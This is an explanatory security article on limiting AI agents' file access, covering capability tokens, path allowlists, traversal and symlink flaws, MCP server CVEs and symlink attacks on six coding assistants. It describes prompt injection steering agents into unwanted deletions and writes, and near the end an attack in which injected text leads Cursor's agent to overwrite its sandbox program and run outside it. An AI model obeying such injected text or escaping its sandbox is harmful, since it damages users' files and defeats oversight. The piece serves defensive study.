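# Capability tokens, HMAC leases and path allowlists for limiting an AI agent's file access

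## What a file-access check has to decide

An AI agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next tool, until the task is finished. Many agents have tools that read, write or delete files on the computer where they run, and the people who deploy them want to limit which files those tools can reach. Developers do this with a gate, which is code outside the model that allows or denies each call before it runs. A gate usually checks that the call carries a valid, unexpired credential for the action and that the requested path is inside the path allowlist, the list of folders or files the agent may touch. Any path outside the allowlist is denied.

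Both checks can pass when they should fail. A path can lead outside the allowed folder even though it looks harmless, and an outsider can trick an agent into misusing a permission it rightly holds. Programmers knew about both problems long before language models existed, but far more software now has them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

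### From the tool call to the disk

Suppose a user lets an agent work in the folder /work/reports, and the agent needs to read /work/reports/march.txt. The model produces a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments, which other software carries out. Here the tool name might be "read_file" and the argument is the path. We'll call this request A.

Many agents send such calls over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, describes this exchange. The model selects a tool, a client program sends the call to a server, and the server runs the tool and returns the result to the client, which passes it to the model. The specification requires servers to validate all inputs and implement "proper access controls". The gate can sit in the client, in the server or between them.

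Surapani and colleagues argue that the tool call is the right moment to decide on permission. Giving the agent a broad credential when it starts and trusting it from then on works badly because the user who set the task, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. Checking every access at the point of use is an old computer security principle called complete mediation.

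If the gate allows request A, the server asks the operating system to open the file, and the operating system runs its own check. On Linux, as Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* explains, each file has three sets of permission bits, one for its owner, one for a group of users and one for everybody else. The kernel, the core of the operating system, chooses a set by comparing the user ID of the calling process with the file's owner. It then checks the read, write and execute bits in that set, without considering the agent's task.

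A tool server that the user starts normally runs under the user's own ID, so the kernel lets it open any file the user could open, including the reports, private keys, tax returns and saved passwords. This is called ambient authority, meaning permission that a program has because of who runs it and that is available to every request it handles. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay from a company that sells code-security tools, credits the term to Mark Miller and Dean Tribble and points out that a word processor has the same access, so it too could delete its user's tax returns. An agent differs in that it can act on instructions in the documents it opens, which word processors seldom do.

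Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows why it matters where a file-access check runs. Anthropic says that in Manual mode, the program prompts the user before its file tools read or write outside the folder where it started. That boundary is only a prompt, so an approved shell command can still write anywhere the user's account can. Anthropic also offers a sandbox for shell commands. According to a University of Vermont guide, the permission rules run inside the Claude Code process before a tool starts, while the kernel enforces the sandbox whatever the command does. The sandbox does not cover the built-in tool for reading files. By default, sandboxed commands can write only in the working folder but can read the whole computer except for certain denied directories.

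### How a path becomes a file

A path is text, and the file it leads to depends on what is on the disk when the system follows it. On Linux, the kernel starts from the root directory if the path is absolute, meaning it begins with "/", and from the process's current working directory if the path is relative. It then looks up the components between the slashes one at a time, each in the directory it has reached so far. The component ".." means the parent of that directory.

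A component may also be a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another file or folder. The kernel follows the link and continues from its target. Links can point to other links, and the kernel stops after 40 in a single path. The last component need not exist yet, since the caller may want to create it. If it is a link, the operation determines whether the kernel acts on the link or on its target.

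Directory traversal means reaching a file outside the allowed folder through a path that the check accepts. MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this flaw "path traversal" and lists it as "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning products. Different kinds of check accept such paths for different reasons.

A lexical check examines the text of the path without consulting the file system. The simplest version tests whether the path starts with "/work/reports". Request B names /work/reports/../payroll.txt, which passes this test, but the ".." leads back to /work, so the file that opens is /work/payroll.txt. MITRE's catalogue entry includes a file-deletion routine with the same mistake. The test also accepts request C, which names /work/reports-old/march.txt, because the sibling folder's name begins with the same letters. A more careful lexical check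 rejects both requests by first removing each ".." along with the folder before it, then comparing whole folder names, so "reports-old" doesn't match "reports".

Joining an externally supplied filename to the allowed folder doesn't guarantee that the resulting path lies inside that folder, though some programs assume it does. MITRE gives the example of Python's standard path-joining function, which discards the folder if the filename is an absolute path.

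Request D defeats any lexical check. The folder /work/reports contains a link named "archive" that points to /work/keys, and the request names /work/reports/archive/signing.key. The path contains no ".." and every folder name is right, so a check has to read the disk to find that "archive" leads outside /work/reports.

A resolved check therefore follows links and ".." components first, then compares the location the path actually reaches. Most programming languages have a function for this, often called realpath, and MITRE recommends using it before validation. Without this step, a lexical check can approve one file while the system opens another. For example, suppose /work/reports/archive is a link to /work/keys. A lexical check shortens /work/reports/archive/../march.txt to /work/reports/march.txt, which is allowed, but the Linux kernel follows the link to /work/keys, goes up to /work,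 and opens /work/march.txt. Neil (2025) notes in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, an article for Go programmers, that Windows instead cancels the folder name and the ".." without looking at the folder, even if it does not exist. A gate that must run on both systems has to account for this difference.

Request E also passes the resolved check. It names /work/reports/draft.txt, which is an ordinary file when the gate resolves the path. Before the tool opens the file, another process replaces it with a link to something outside the folder. This kind of change between the check and the opening is called a check-to-use race. A better comparison wouldn't help, because the comparison was correct when the gate made it. The fix is to check the path as part of opening the file, which the Linux call openat2 makes possible.

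How much D and E matter depends on who can change the folder. Neil accepts that validating the text can be enough if attackers have no access to the local file system. He adds that attackers often get some access without an account on the machine, for instance when a program unpacks an archive containing a link. Agents routinely unpack archives and download code projects, so the assumption that nobody else has arranged the folder's contents is weak for them.

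### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

A program can misuse a permission it rightly holds even when the file path is ordinary. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its FORTRAN compiler in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file named STAT in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", the right to write files in its own directory. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file named BILL. A user learned that name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system,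 which opened the file because the compiler held the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that none works. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse only BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one was added. The output routine was correct until the compiler received its license, and nobody could have discovered the problem without examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

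He argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its license and the user who invoked it, and had no way to specify which to use for a given write. Tymshare tried a system call that let a program switch between the two. Soon some applications needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. By then, the rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors".

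A confused deputy, then, is a program tricked into using its own permission for someone who lacks that permission. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a formal version. Let U be a user, D a deputy, and (o, r) a privilege, that is, an operation o on a resource r. Write Priv(U) for the set of privileges that U holds. A confused deputy occurs when four conditions hold together:

1. (o, r) is not in Priv(U).
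2. (o, r) is in Priv(D).
3. U sends a request to D.
4. As a consequence of that request, D carries out (o, r).

At Tymshare, o was writing, r was the billing file (BILL) and D was the compiler. Taken literally, the four conditions also cover the compiler's legitimate write to STAT. The user had no right to write to STAT, the compiler did, and it wrote there because the user ran it. The two writes differ in who chose the file, since the compiler's own code named STAT and the user named BILL. Gallo adds this element, called designation, in a later refinement, and it matters most for file access.

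### Access lists, capabilities and tokens

An access list records what each user may do to a file, and the system checks the caller's identity against it. The Linux permission bits are a short access list. With an access list, a program gets a file's name from one place and the right to open it from another. At Tymshare, the name came from the user and the right came from the license.

A capability joins the two. It is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. In Hardy's solution the compiler holds a capability for STAT and receives another from the user for the debugging output. It writes statistics through its own capability and debugging output through the user's. A user who has no capability for BILL has nothing to hand over, and knowing the name is of no use. (Linux also uses the word "capabilities" for the separate powers into which it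 divides the administrator's privileges. Those are a different thing.)

Hardy writes that the capability systems he later built were usually smaller than comparable access-list systems and performed excellently, but he was the senior architect of a company that made one, and the paper gives no measurements. He also warns that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. This warning is more relevant to agents, because a gate on an ordinary Linux machine creates such a mixture. The gate may require a capability for each tool call, but the kernel still checks access by user ID, so any access that bypasses the gate relies on ambient authority.

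Agents and tool servers communicate by messages, so a capability has to be sent between them as data. A capability token is an unforgeable credential that names what its holder may do, and to what. Its scope is the set of tools, actions and resources it covers. An identifier alone does not grant permission. When an MCP server keeps state between calls, such as a shopping cart, it gives the model an identifier to send back in later calls. If the server authenticates its callers, Model Context Protocol classes that identifier as "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorization on every call.

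A lease is a capability token that expires after a short time or a set number of uses, so a stolen or forgotten one soon stops working. Anthropic uses credentials of this type for the feature that connects its web interface to a Claude Code process on the user's machine. Each credential has a single purpose and expires independently of the others.

An HMAC, or keyed hash, is one way to make a token unforgeable. The issuer computes a short tag from the token's contents and a secret key, and attaches it to the token. The gate uses the same key to recompute the tag and compares the two. If someone without the key alters the folder or the expiry time, the tags will not match. Tokens known as macaroons chain such tags together, which lets a holder narrow a token but never widen it. An HMAC tag authenticates only the token. If the scope is "files under /work/reports", the gate must still work out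 whether the requested path lies there, so requests B to E remain as hard to decide as before.

### When the deputy reads untrusted text

The compiler followed fixed code, so with capabilities available, a programmer could attach the right authority at each of the two places where it wrote files. A language model has no such places, because it receives the user's instructions, the documents it reads and the results of earlier tool calls as one run of text, and generates its next tool call from all of it. Prompt injection exploits this with text in a document, message or tool result that steers the model as if it were an instruction.

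In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, can be prevented because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next token (here a fragment of text, not a credential) and has no such separation. Researchers train models to prioritize genuine instructions and mark untrusted passages for them. David C thinks these methods lower the odds of a successful attack, but doubts that any will eliminate the risk. He advises designers to rely on deterministic safeguards outside the model, and to assume that an attacker who controls what the model reads can use any tool the model can.

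Semgrep's essay gives an example of narrow tokens as a safeguard. A user asks for a summary of quarterly reports, and the agent receives a token for reading and listing one reports folder, valid for five minutes. A report contains text that steers the agent into calling the delete tool. The server refuses because no token covers deletion. This is a design proposal without test results, but the logic is sound as long as the harmful action differs from the actions the task requires.

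In Request F, the user asks the agent to clear old drafts out of /work/reports, so the agent holds a token for deleting files in that folder. A sentence in one of the drafts steers the model toward deleting /work/reports/april.txt, which the user did not want touched. The path is inside the folder and involves no links or race condition. The token is genuine, unexpired and held by its rightful holder. As Gallo points out, holding a token establishes that the holder may perform an action, but not whose request the action serves. Binding the token more tightly to the agent would not help, because the agent itself is making the call.

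F can happen without an attacker. If the model misunderstands which files are drafts, Gallo's first condition fails, because the user who made the request has the right to delete april.txt. The deletion is then an error rather than a case of a confused deputy, but the gate receives the same call and the user still loses the file.

In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that issues the same command to delete a file in two situations, one a legitimate cleanup and the other an attack. A rule based only on the command must either block the cleanup or allow the attack. Telling the two apart requires knowing whose instruction led to the action, what the user wanted to achieve, whether the action serves that aim, and which information flows the system permits. The framework represents this knowledge with idealized functions, and Siu and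 colleagues acknowledge that perfect versions may not exist in practice.

The table shows how three path checks handle the six requests. In every row, the agent holds a valid token for the requested action on files under /work/reports. Only request A should be allowed.

| Request | Path in the call | Text starts with "/work/reports" | ".." cancelled, whole folder names compared | Links followed, then location compared |
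|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a file in the folder | /work/reports/march.txt | allow | allow | allow |
| B: climbs out with ".." | /work/reports/../payroll.txt | allow | deny | deny |
| C: sibling folder | /work/reports-old/march.txt | allow | deny | deny |
| D: link to /work/keys | /work/reports/archive/signing.key | allow | allow | deny |
| E: target swapped after the check | /work/reports/draft.txt | allow | allow | allow |
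| F: allowed file, unwanted action | /work/reports/april.txt | allow | allow | allow |

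## The Filesystem MCP server and checking a path as text

Anthropic publishes reference MCP servers for other developers to use and copy. One of them, the Filesystem server, gives an agent access to files on the user's computer. It had about 2.8 million downloads a month in September 2026, according to *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server* (Eve, 2026), a vulnerability report on a security mailing list.

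Glama, a directory of MCP servers, hosts a copy of the source code, which defines fourteen tools. An agent can use them to read, write, edit, move, list and search for files, create folders, and look up details such as a file's size. None of the tools deletes anything, although the feature list in Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server* includes deleting folders. An agent can still destroy a file's contents, because the writing tool replaces existing files without warning.

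The user lists the allowed directories in the client's configuration file, and the client passes them to the server at startup. Newer versions of the server also accept directories from the client through an MCP feature called roots. These replace the whole configured list, so the agent may be able to reach directories that aren't in the file. The MCP specification deprecated roots in version 2026-07-28 and recommends passing directories through tool parameters, resource addresses or the server's configuration instead.

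### The check before July 2025

Before it touches a file, the server runs the requested path through a function, validatePath, which either refuses the path or returns one for the tool to open. Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, found two flaws in this function in 2025. The code that Beber, in *EscapeRoute*, reproduces works as follows:

1. Replace a leading "~" with the user's home folder.
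2. Make the path absolute, starting from the server's own working directory if it is relative, and cancel each ".." in the text.
3. Test whether the result begins with the text of an allowed directory. If it doesn't, refuse.
4. Ask the operating system where the path really leads, and apply the same test to that location. If it fails, raise an error.
5. If it passes, return the real location.
6. If anything in step 4 raised an error, find the real location of the requested path's parent folder and apply the test to that. If it passes, return the path from step 2.

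Steps 1 to 3 are a lexical check and step 4 is a resolved check. Step 5 returns the location that the function has just tested, so the tool can't approve one file and open another because ".." resolves differently in the text than on disk. Step 6 handles new files, which have no real location yet, by checking the folder that will hold them.

### A shared prefix: CVE-2025-53110

CVE-2025-53110 identifies a publicly disclosed flaw in the comparison used in steps 3, 4 and 6. The comparison only tested whether one string began with another.

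Request C, for /work/reports-old/march.txt, passes step 3 because its path starts with the text of the allowed directory, /work/reports. The path contains no links, so step 4 produces the same text and the same test passes again. Resolving the path doesn't help here because the error is in the comparison, which accepts any path that starts with that text, even if the file is outside the directory.

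This can happen without anyone preparing the disk, because people often name backups and old copies by adding to the original folder's name. Johann Rehberger found the flaw independently and described it in Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*. In his example, a user who allows /mnt/finance/data also exposes /mnt/finance/data-archived. The flaw also exposed single files whose names began with the same text.

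To state the repair exactly, let *a* be the allowed directory and *p* the requested path, both absolute and with every ".." already removed. The old test accepted *p* if

*p* begins with *a*.

The correct test accepts *p* if

*p* = *a*, or *p* begins with *a* + "/".

The server now checks whether request C starts with "/work/reports/". It refuses the request because the fourteenth character is a hyphen, not a slash. Request A has a slash there, so it passes. Comparing whole folder names gives the same results.

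The clause *p* = *a* lets an agent list the allowed directory itself, whose path has no trailing slash. If the user allows the root directory, adding a slash produces "//", which no cleaned path begins with, so that case needs its own rule. Another server whose code Glama hosts handles both cases. A code comment in a different server, mark3labs's *Filesystem MCP Server*, warns about the same mistake, with /tmp/foo and /tmp/foobar as the example. The mistake is easy to make, and *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code had it too.

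### A link and a misplaced error: CVE-2025-53109

CVE-2025-53109 concerns links inside an allowed directory that lead outside it. In step 4, the server found that the link's target was outside the directory and raised an error, but in step 6 it treated every error as a sign that the file did not exist yet.

In a variant of request D, which we'll call D2, the requested path is /work/reports/latest.key, which is a link to /work/keys/signing.key. Step 3 passes. Step 4 follows the link, correctly finds that the target is outside the allowed directories, and raises "Access denied". The error handler catches and discards this error, then goes to step 6, which checks the parent of the requested path. That parent, /work/reports, is allowed, so the function returns /work/reports/latest.key. When the tool opens that path, the operating system follows the link to the signing key.

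The old code refuses the original request D, which names /work/reports/archive/signing.key, where "archive" is the link. Step 4 raises the same error, but the parent is now /work/reports/archive, whose real location is /work/keys. Step 6 therefore refuses the request, with a misleading message that the parent directory does not exist. The old code thus stops a path that passes through a link but allows one that ends in a link. A developer who tested only request D would have concluded that the protection worked.

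Step 4 can also produce an error when the operating system finds no file at the end of the path. Step 6 was written to handle this case. A repair has to send only that error to the fallback and treat a refusal as final. Even then, a link whose target does not exist yet looks like a new file, so the writing tool must also avoid following links when it creates a file.

None of the server's tools creates links, so an attacker must place one some other way. In Beber's demonstration, an unprivileged user of the same computer makes the link, and the agent runs on behalf of a more privileged user. A downloaded project or an unpacked archive could also contain a link. Beber first used the prefix flaw to place the link in a sibling folder, although a link in the allowed directory would also have worked. Writing through links is worse than reading through them, because operating systems run the contents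 of certain files when a user logs in. Beber used this to make the computer start a program.

During the tests, Claude compared the folder it had opened with the server's list of allowed directories and said this might be a security vulnerability, but the server had already carried out the request.

### Dates, scores and fixed versions

Beber found and reported both flaws on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged them on 1 May and released fixes on 1 July. Rehberger reported the prefix flaw on 1 June, and Anthropic replied that it was already tracking the issue. Rehberger credits Beber with reporting it first.

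The severity scores differ because the databases use different versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. The project's own advisories, in OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) for the link flaw and OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) for the prefix flaw, give both 7.3, or "high", under version 4. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the prefix flaw the same score. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) gives it 9.6, or "critical", under version 3.1. The inputs also differ. The version 4 score is for an attack that depends on some existing condition, and it counts loss of confidentiality and integrity only on other systems, not on the server itself. The version 3.1 score is for an easy attack with a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

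The sources also differ on the fixed versions. The project's advisories list versions before 0.6.3 and 2025.7.1 as affected, while OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01. The project had changed its numbering scheme, which probably explains some of the confusion. All the sources recommend some form of 2025.7.1, and that version and later ones include both fixes.

### The rewritten check

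Anthropic rewrote large parts of the server around this time to support roots, and Rehberger found that the new version no longer had the prefix flaw. The server now resolves links in the allowed directories at startup. When a request arrives, it also resolves the requested path and checks whether the result lies within an allowed directory, so it compares real locations.

The table compares the two versions, with /work/reports as the only allowed directory. The server doesn't check a capability token, so whether it allows a request depends only on the path. It also has no deletion tool, so request F here replaces the contents of april.txt.

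| Request | Before July 2025 | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| A: a file in the folder | allow | allow |
| B: climbs out with ".." | deny: step 2 cancels the ".." | deny |
| C: sibling folder | allow: the text has the same prefix | deny |
| D: passes through a link | deny, with the wrong message | deny |
| D2: ends in a link | allow: the error leads to step 6 | deny |
| E: target swapped after the check | allow | allow for reading; writing replaces the link |
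| F: allowed file, unwanted action | allow | allow |

For request E, the result depends on whether the tool reads or writes. When reading, the server still validates the path and opens it in separate steps, so another process can replace the file in between. Writing is safer because, as *Security Report*, an issue on a different file server, explains, the official server writes to a temporary file and then renames it into place. Renaming replaces a link at the destination instead of following it.

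Tools that search or list many folders need to run the check more than once. Eve examined a file server by another developer that blocked a direct read through a link but returned the same file's contents in a search, because the search tool had checked only the folder where it started. Eve found that Anthropic's server checks the real location of every entry as it descends. The copy of the code that Glama hosts still has a smaller leak. Its tool for listing files with their sizes looks up each size with a function that follows links, so it can reveal the size of a file outside the allowed directory, though not its contents.

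### Other spellings of the same path

Comparing whole components still assumes each file has one spelling. Windows and macOS normally ignore letter case in file names, so "Reports" and "reports" lead to the same folder, while on Linux they can be different folders. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, can represent "é" as one character or as "e" followed by a combining accent. macOS treats the two forms as the same name, but Linux does not. Windows also reserves names such as NUL and CON for devices, and has traditionally opened the device even when the path puts the name inside an ordinary folder.

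When letter case or accents differ, an allowlist that compares spellings exactly usually errs on the safe side by refusing a file the user meant to allow. The other server whose code Glama hosts ignores case only for the drive letter on Windows, and all2md, a document converter with its own MCP server, accounts for case on systems that ignore it. Ignoring case everywhere would be unsafe, because on Linux a gate that converts both paths to lower case would accept /work/Reports when the user had allowed only /work/reports. Lists of forbidden names have the opposite weakness, since an exact comparison lets through any alternative spelling the developer forgot. A device name can pass even a correct allowlist, because its path, read as text, is inside the allowed folder.

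Anthropic's rewritten server has had its own trouble with Windows paths. The address of a shared network folder begins with two backslashes, and cleaning the path could remove one of them. Windows then treated the address as a folder on the local drive, and the server refused every file in the share. Relative paths also caused refusals, because the server looked for them in its own working directory, which might not be an allowed one. *fix*, a change olaservo proposed to the project, would make the server try the allowed directories first.

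Encoded text has caused path checks to allow access they should have refused. Web addresses can represent characters by codes, such as "%20" for a space, so a check made before decoding may examine different text from what later reaches the file system. A path can also be part of a longer address. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in lanhu-mcp, a server for managing project messages. One of its tools extracts a project number from a web address and puts it into a file path. The developer expected digits but never checked for them, so other text could lead to another folder. The tool's schema described the argument only as a string, and a gate looking for arguments that resemble file paths would have missed it.

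In Sun and colleagues' tests, the model at first replaced the suspicious value with an ordinary number, which hid the flaw. The researchers had to reword the request several times before the value reached the file system unchanged. An unsafe tool can therefore look safe in a brief test if the model replaces suspicious arguments before calling it.

The safest time to check a path is after all decoding, on the value the tool will use. Model Context Protocol's *path_security*, part of the official Python toolkit, has a function for this that joins a value taken from an address to a base folder and raises an error if the result resolves outside that folder. Huang and colleagues found no equivalent in the official TypeScript toolkit, so developers have to write their own comparison.

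### Later flaws in the Git server

Anthropic's Git server lets an agent work with code repositories. A user could start it with an option that restricted it to one repository, but the server never checked the repository path in later tool calls against that restriction. A call could therefore name any other repository that the server process could open, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025). The fix resolves both paths, including links, and checks that the requested path lies within the allowed one before any Git operation begins. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1623* credits Yarden Porat with reporting the flaw.

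The databases again differ on this flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) scores it 6.4 ("medium") and lists 2025.12.17 as the fixed version, while GitLab scores it 8.1 and lists 2025.12.18. He, Patel and Wang (2026) call it critical in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* and describe an incomplete check that alternate path encodings might defeat. The advisory, which is closer to the source on this point, describes the check as missing altogether. Without a check, an attacker would not have needed unusual encodings.

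Two more flaws show why checking the repository path was not enough. In CVE-2025-68143, the tool that creates a repository accepted any location on the disk. Huang and colleagues explain that it could turn a folder of private keys into a repository, after which other tools could display the keys without leaving that repository. Those later calls would pass a check against the new repository's boundary. The sequence could be stopped only at the first call, and Anthropic removed the tool that creates repositories.

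The December repair covered the argument that named the repository, but CVE-2026-27735 involved a different one, the list of files to stage, or prepare for the next recorded version. The staging tool did not check that these files were inside the repository. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) traces this to a Python library that accepted relative paths leading out of the repository. A later commit and push could send the files' contents to another computer. Version 2026.1.14 stages files through the Git program itself, which rejects such paths.

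The Filesystem server has an explicit list of allowed directories, but many tools don't, and "outside" then needs another definition. Huang and colleagues write *E(t, a)* for the reads and writes that a tool *t* performs when it receives arguments *a*. They collect these over *A(t)*, the set of arguments that an attacker can influence:

Reach(*t*) = ⋃ *E(t, a)*, for all *a* in *A(t)*.

The paper defines *B(t; d)* as the set of reads and writes that the tool's description and its deployment *d* justify. The tool has this kind of flaw if Reach(*t*) includes anything outside *B(t; d)*. For the staging tool, *B(t; d)* covers files in the chosen repository, so a private key elsewhere on the disk is in Reach(*t*) but not in *B(t; d)*. If a tool has a vague name and no configured folder, someone has to infer *B(t; d)*, and people may reasonably disagree about what it should include.

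### How common these flaws are

The largest 2026 count comes from the same study by Huang and colleagues, who catalogued 21,097 entries for MCP servers in nine registries. They could run only some of the servers, and their source code analysis produced results for 4,292. A language model read the code, traced how path arguments reached file operations and looked for checks. It reported 10,304 possible flaws in 2,818 servers, or 65.7% of those analysed. About 36% of the reports concerned paths with no validation. Another 62% fell into four classes: prefix comparison, traversal through web addresses, races involving links, and lists of forbidden patterns. These main classes don't separate out flaws involving letter case, Unicode forms or device names, so the study gives no estimate of how common those are.

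This does not mean that two-thirds of servers are open to attack, because some of the reports about web addresses involved no local files, and one repository could produce many reports. The top 5% of flagged repositories accounted for 18.7% of the reports. Huang and colleagues tested the classifier that detects faulty path checks on 297 findings that people had labelled. It was right in 95.3% of the cases it flagged and missed one of the 142 real cases.

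They also confirmed 150 cases by running the tools. In most cases, they planted a fake secret outside the folder that the tool seemed to need and tested whether a call could return it. They then placed the tool in a sandbox limited to that folder, and checked that an ordinary call still worked and that the harmful one no longer revealed the secret. This is much stronger evidence than a report based on source code, but it depends on inferences about which folder each tool needed, and Huang and colleagues did not measure how accurate those inferences were. The 150 cases also can't give a rate for all servers, because the researchers selected the most promising candidates.

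Counts of disclosed flaws are smaller. He and colleagues searched the CVE database for records from January 2025 to February 2026 and found 119 that mentioned MCP. They kept 24 after removing duplicates, unusable entries and records where MCP stood for something else. Five of the 24 were path traversal. Neither Filesystem server flaw is among them, although both records fall within the search period and name the Model Context Protocol in full, so the set is incomplete even for well-known cases. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collects 53 flaws, nine of them path traversal. Path traversal's shares of the two sets, 21% and 17%, are close, but they cover only flaws that people found and reported, and the share among all existing flaws may differ.

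Sun and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting a flaw only when a written request led an agent to trigger it with a visible effect. They scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, including command injection, forged network requests and path traversal. The difference between that total and Huang and colleagues' 10,304 is mostly due to what each team counted.

Only 38 of Huang and colleagues' 150 confirmed cases involved getting past an explicit check in the code. A better comparison, like the one that fixed the Filesystem server, would help in those 38. In most of the others, the developer had not written a check.

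## Six coding assistants and links that lead outside the project

A coding assistant is an agent that reads and edits a software project on a developer's computer. Developers often open projects that strangers wrote, and many use Git to copy them. Git recreates symbolic links along with ordinary files, so a project's author can choose where its links point on the developer's machine.

In February 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz began testing what assistants do with such links. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July, covers Amazon Q Developer, Anthropic's Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. In all six, a hostile project could make the agent access files outside the project folder. Wiz presented this as research, and The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reported no sign that it had been used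 in real attacks. Adversa AI's *SymJack* had already described links and misleading approval prompts in five coding agents.

### The name in the prompt and the file on the disk

Wiz's test project contained a link, disguised as a settings file, to the file that lists which keys can log in to the developer's account. The project's instructions asked for a new line in the settings file, and a developer who told the assistant to follow them would expect a harmless local edit. Instead, the operating system followed the link and added the line to the list of keys. If the computer accepted remote logins, the attacker could then log in without a password.

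This is request D2 from the Filesystem server, with a write instead of a read. Let *p* be the path in the tool call and *r(p)* the location it reaches once the system has followed every link. Wiz's advice to developers, put in order, gives a safe sequence for a write:

1. Work out *r(p)*.
2. Check whether *r(p)* is inside the project.
3. If the user has to approve the write, show *r(p)* and warn if it is outside.
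4. Wait for the answer.
5. Write to *r(p)*.

The assistants checked or displayed *p*, or wrote too early, and the write went to *r(p)*.

An approval prompt relies on a person to check the path. If the prompt shows only *p* and not where it leads, that person can do only a lexical check, so even a careful reader would approve the request.

### Missing checks, misleading prompts and early writes

Wiz groups the six products under one name, but they had different faults, which need different repairs.

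Augment lacked all of steps 1 to 4. It had no effective check of the resolved path and did not prompt the user. Wiz placed a link in a project that pointed to a file of fake cloud credentials elsewhere on the computer, then asked the agent whether the project contained any keys. Augment followed the link, read the file and reported a key. It also wrote through links without asking the user before or after.

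Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity did ask the user for approval, but their prompts named the link instead of the file it pointed to. Wiz classes this as a separate weakness from following the link, because the interface misrepresents critical information. In a product that allows edits outside the project with the user's consent, a check on the resolved path can correctly trigger a prompt, but the user still can't make an informed decision if the prompt names only the link.

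Windsurf wrote the edit to disk before displaying buttons to accept or reject it, and Amazon Q Developer wrote the edit and then offered to undo it. Showing *r(p)* at that stage would tell the user what had happened without preventing it. Undoing the edit restores the file, but an attacker may already have used the access the edit gave them.

In several tests the model detected the link. According to Wiz, Claude Code's reasoning included the statement that the settings file was "actually a zsh configuration file" (zsh is a command shell), while the prompt mentioned only project_settings.json. Wiz attributes the same sentence to Augment, so one attribution may be wrong, or the same model may have produced it in both products. Amazon Q's reasoning also identified the link before the write. A developer can't rely on a model to detect every link, but the gate can find a link's target without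 the model.

The table lists the faults Wiz found and each product's latest status. For Augment and Windsurf, that status dates from Wiz's publication on 8 July 2026.

| Product | Fault | CVE | Fixed version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Wrote before approval | CVE-2026-12958 | Language server 1.69.0 | Fixed 27 May 2026 |
| Claude Code | Prompt named the link | None for this report | Disputed: 2.1.32 according to Anthropic; Wiz credits 2.1.173 and later | Report rejected; by late October 2026, editing tools refused a path that is itself a link |
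| Augment | Read and wrote through links without asking | None | None | Acknowledged, no fix |
| Cursor | Prompt named the link; check accepted paths it couldn't resolve | CVE-2026-50549 | 3.0 | Fixed 2 April 2026 |
| Google Antigravity | Prompt named the link | Pending in July 2026 | Update of 22 May 2026 | Fixed |
| Windsurf | Wrote before approval | None | None | Acknowledged, no fix |

### How Cursor's link check failed

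Cursor did try to resolve paths, but the attempt failed. Cato AI Labs, a security research group, found out why, and *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes the cause and a second flaw that involved no link.

Before a write, Cursor's agent resolved the path and checked that the result was inside the project. If the resolution failed, the agent checked the original path instead. A link inside the project then passed the check, and the write followed it to a file outside.

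MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) describes two ways to make path resolution fail. The target might not exist yet, or the agent might have removed read permission from part of the path. A program can often write to a file that it can't read, so the write may succeed even when resolution fails. Cursor treated a location it couldn't resolve as inside the project. The old Filesystem server also had a faulty fallback, but it did resolve and test the parent folder.

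A fix must still let the agent create new files. The gate can look up the last component of the path without following it if it is a link, and check the parent folder instead only if nothing is there, not even a link with a missing target.

In Cato's attack, text in a web search result or an MCP server's reply could steer the agent into creating the link and writing through it, so the project did not have to be hostile. Cursor 2.x ran the agent's terminal commands automatically in a sandbox so that users did not have to approve each one. By writing through the link, the agent could replace the program that enforced the sandbox, and later commands would run outside the sandbox.

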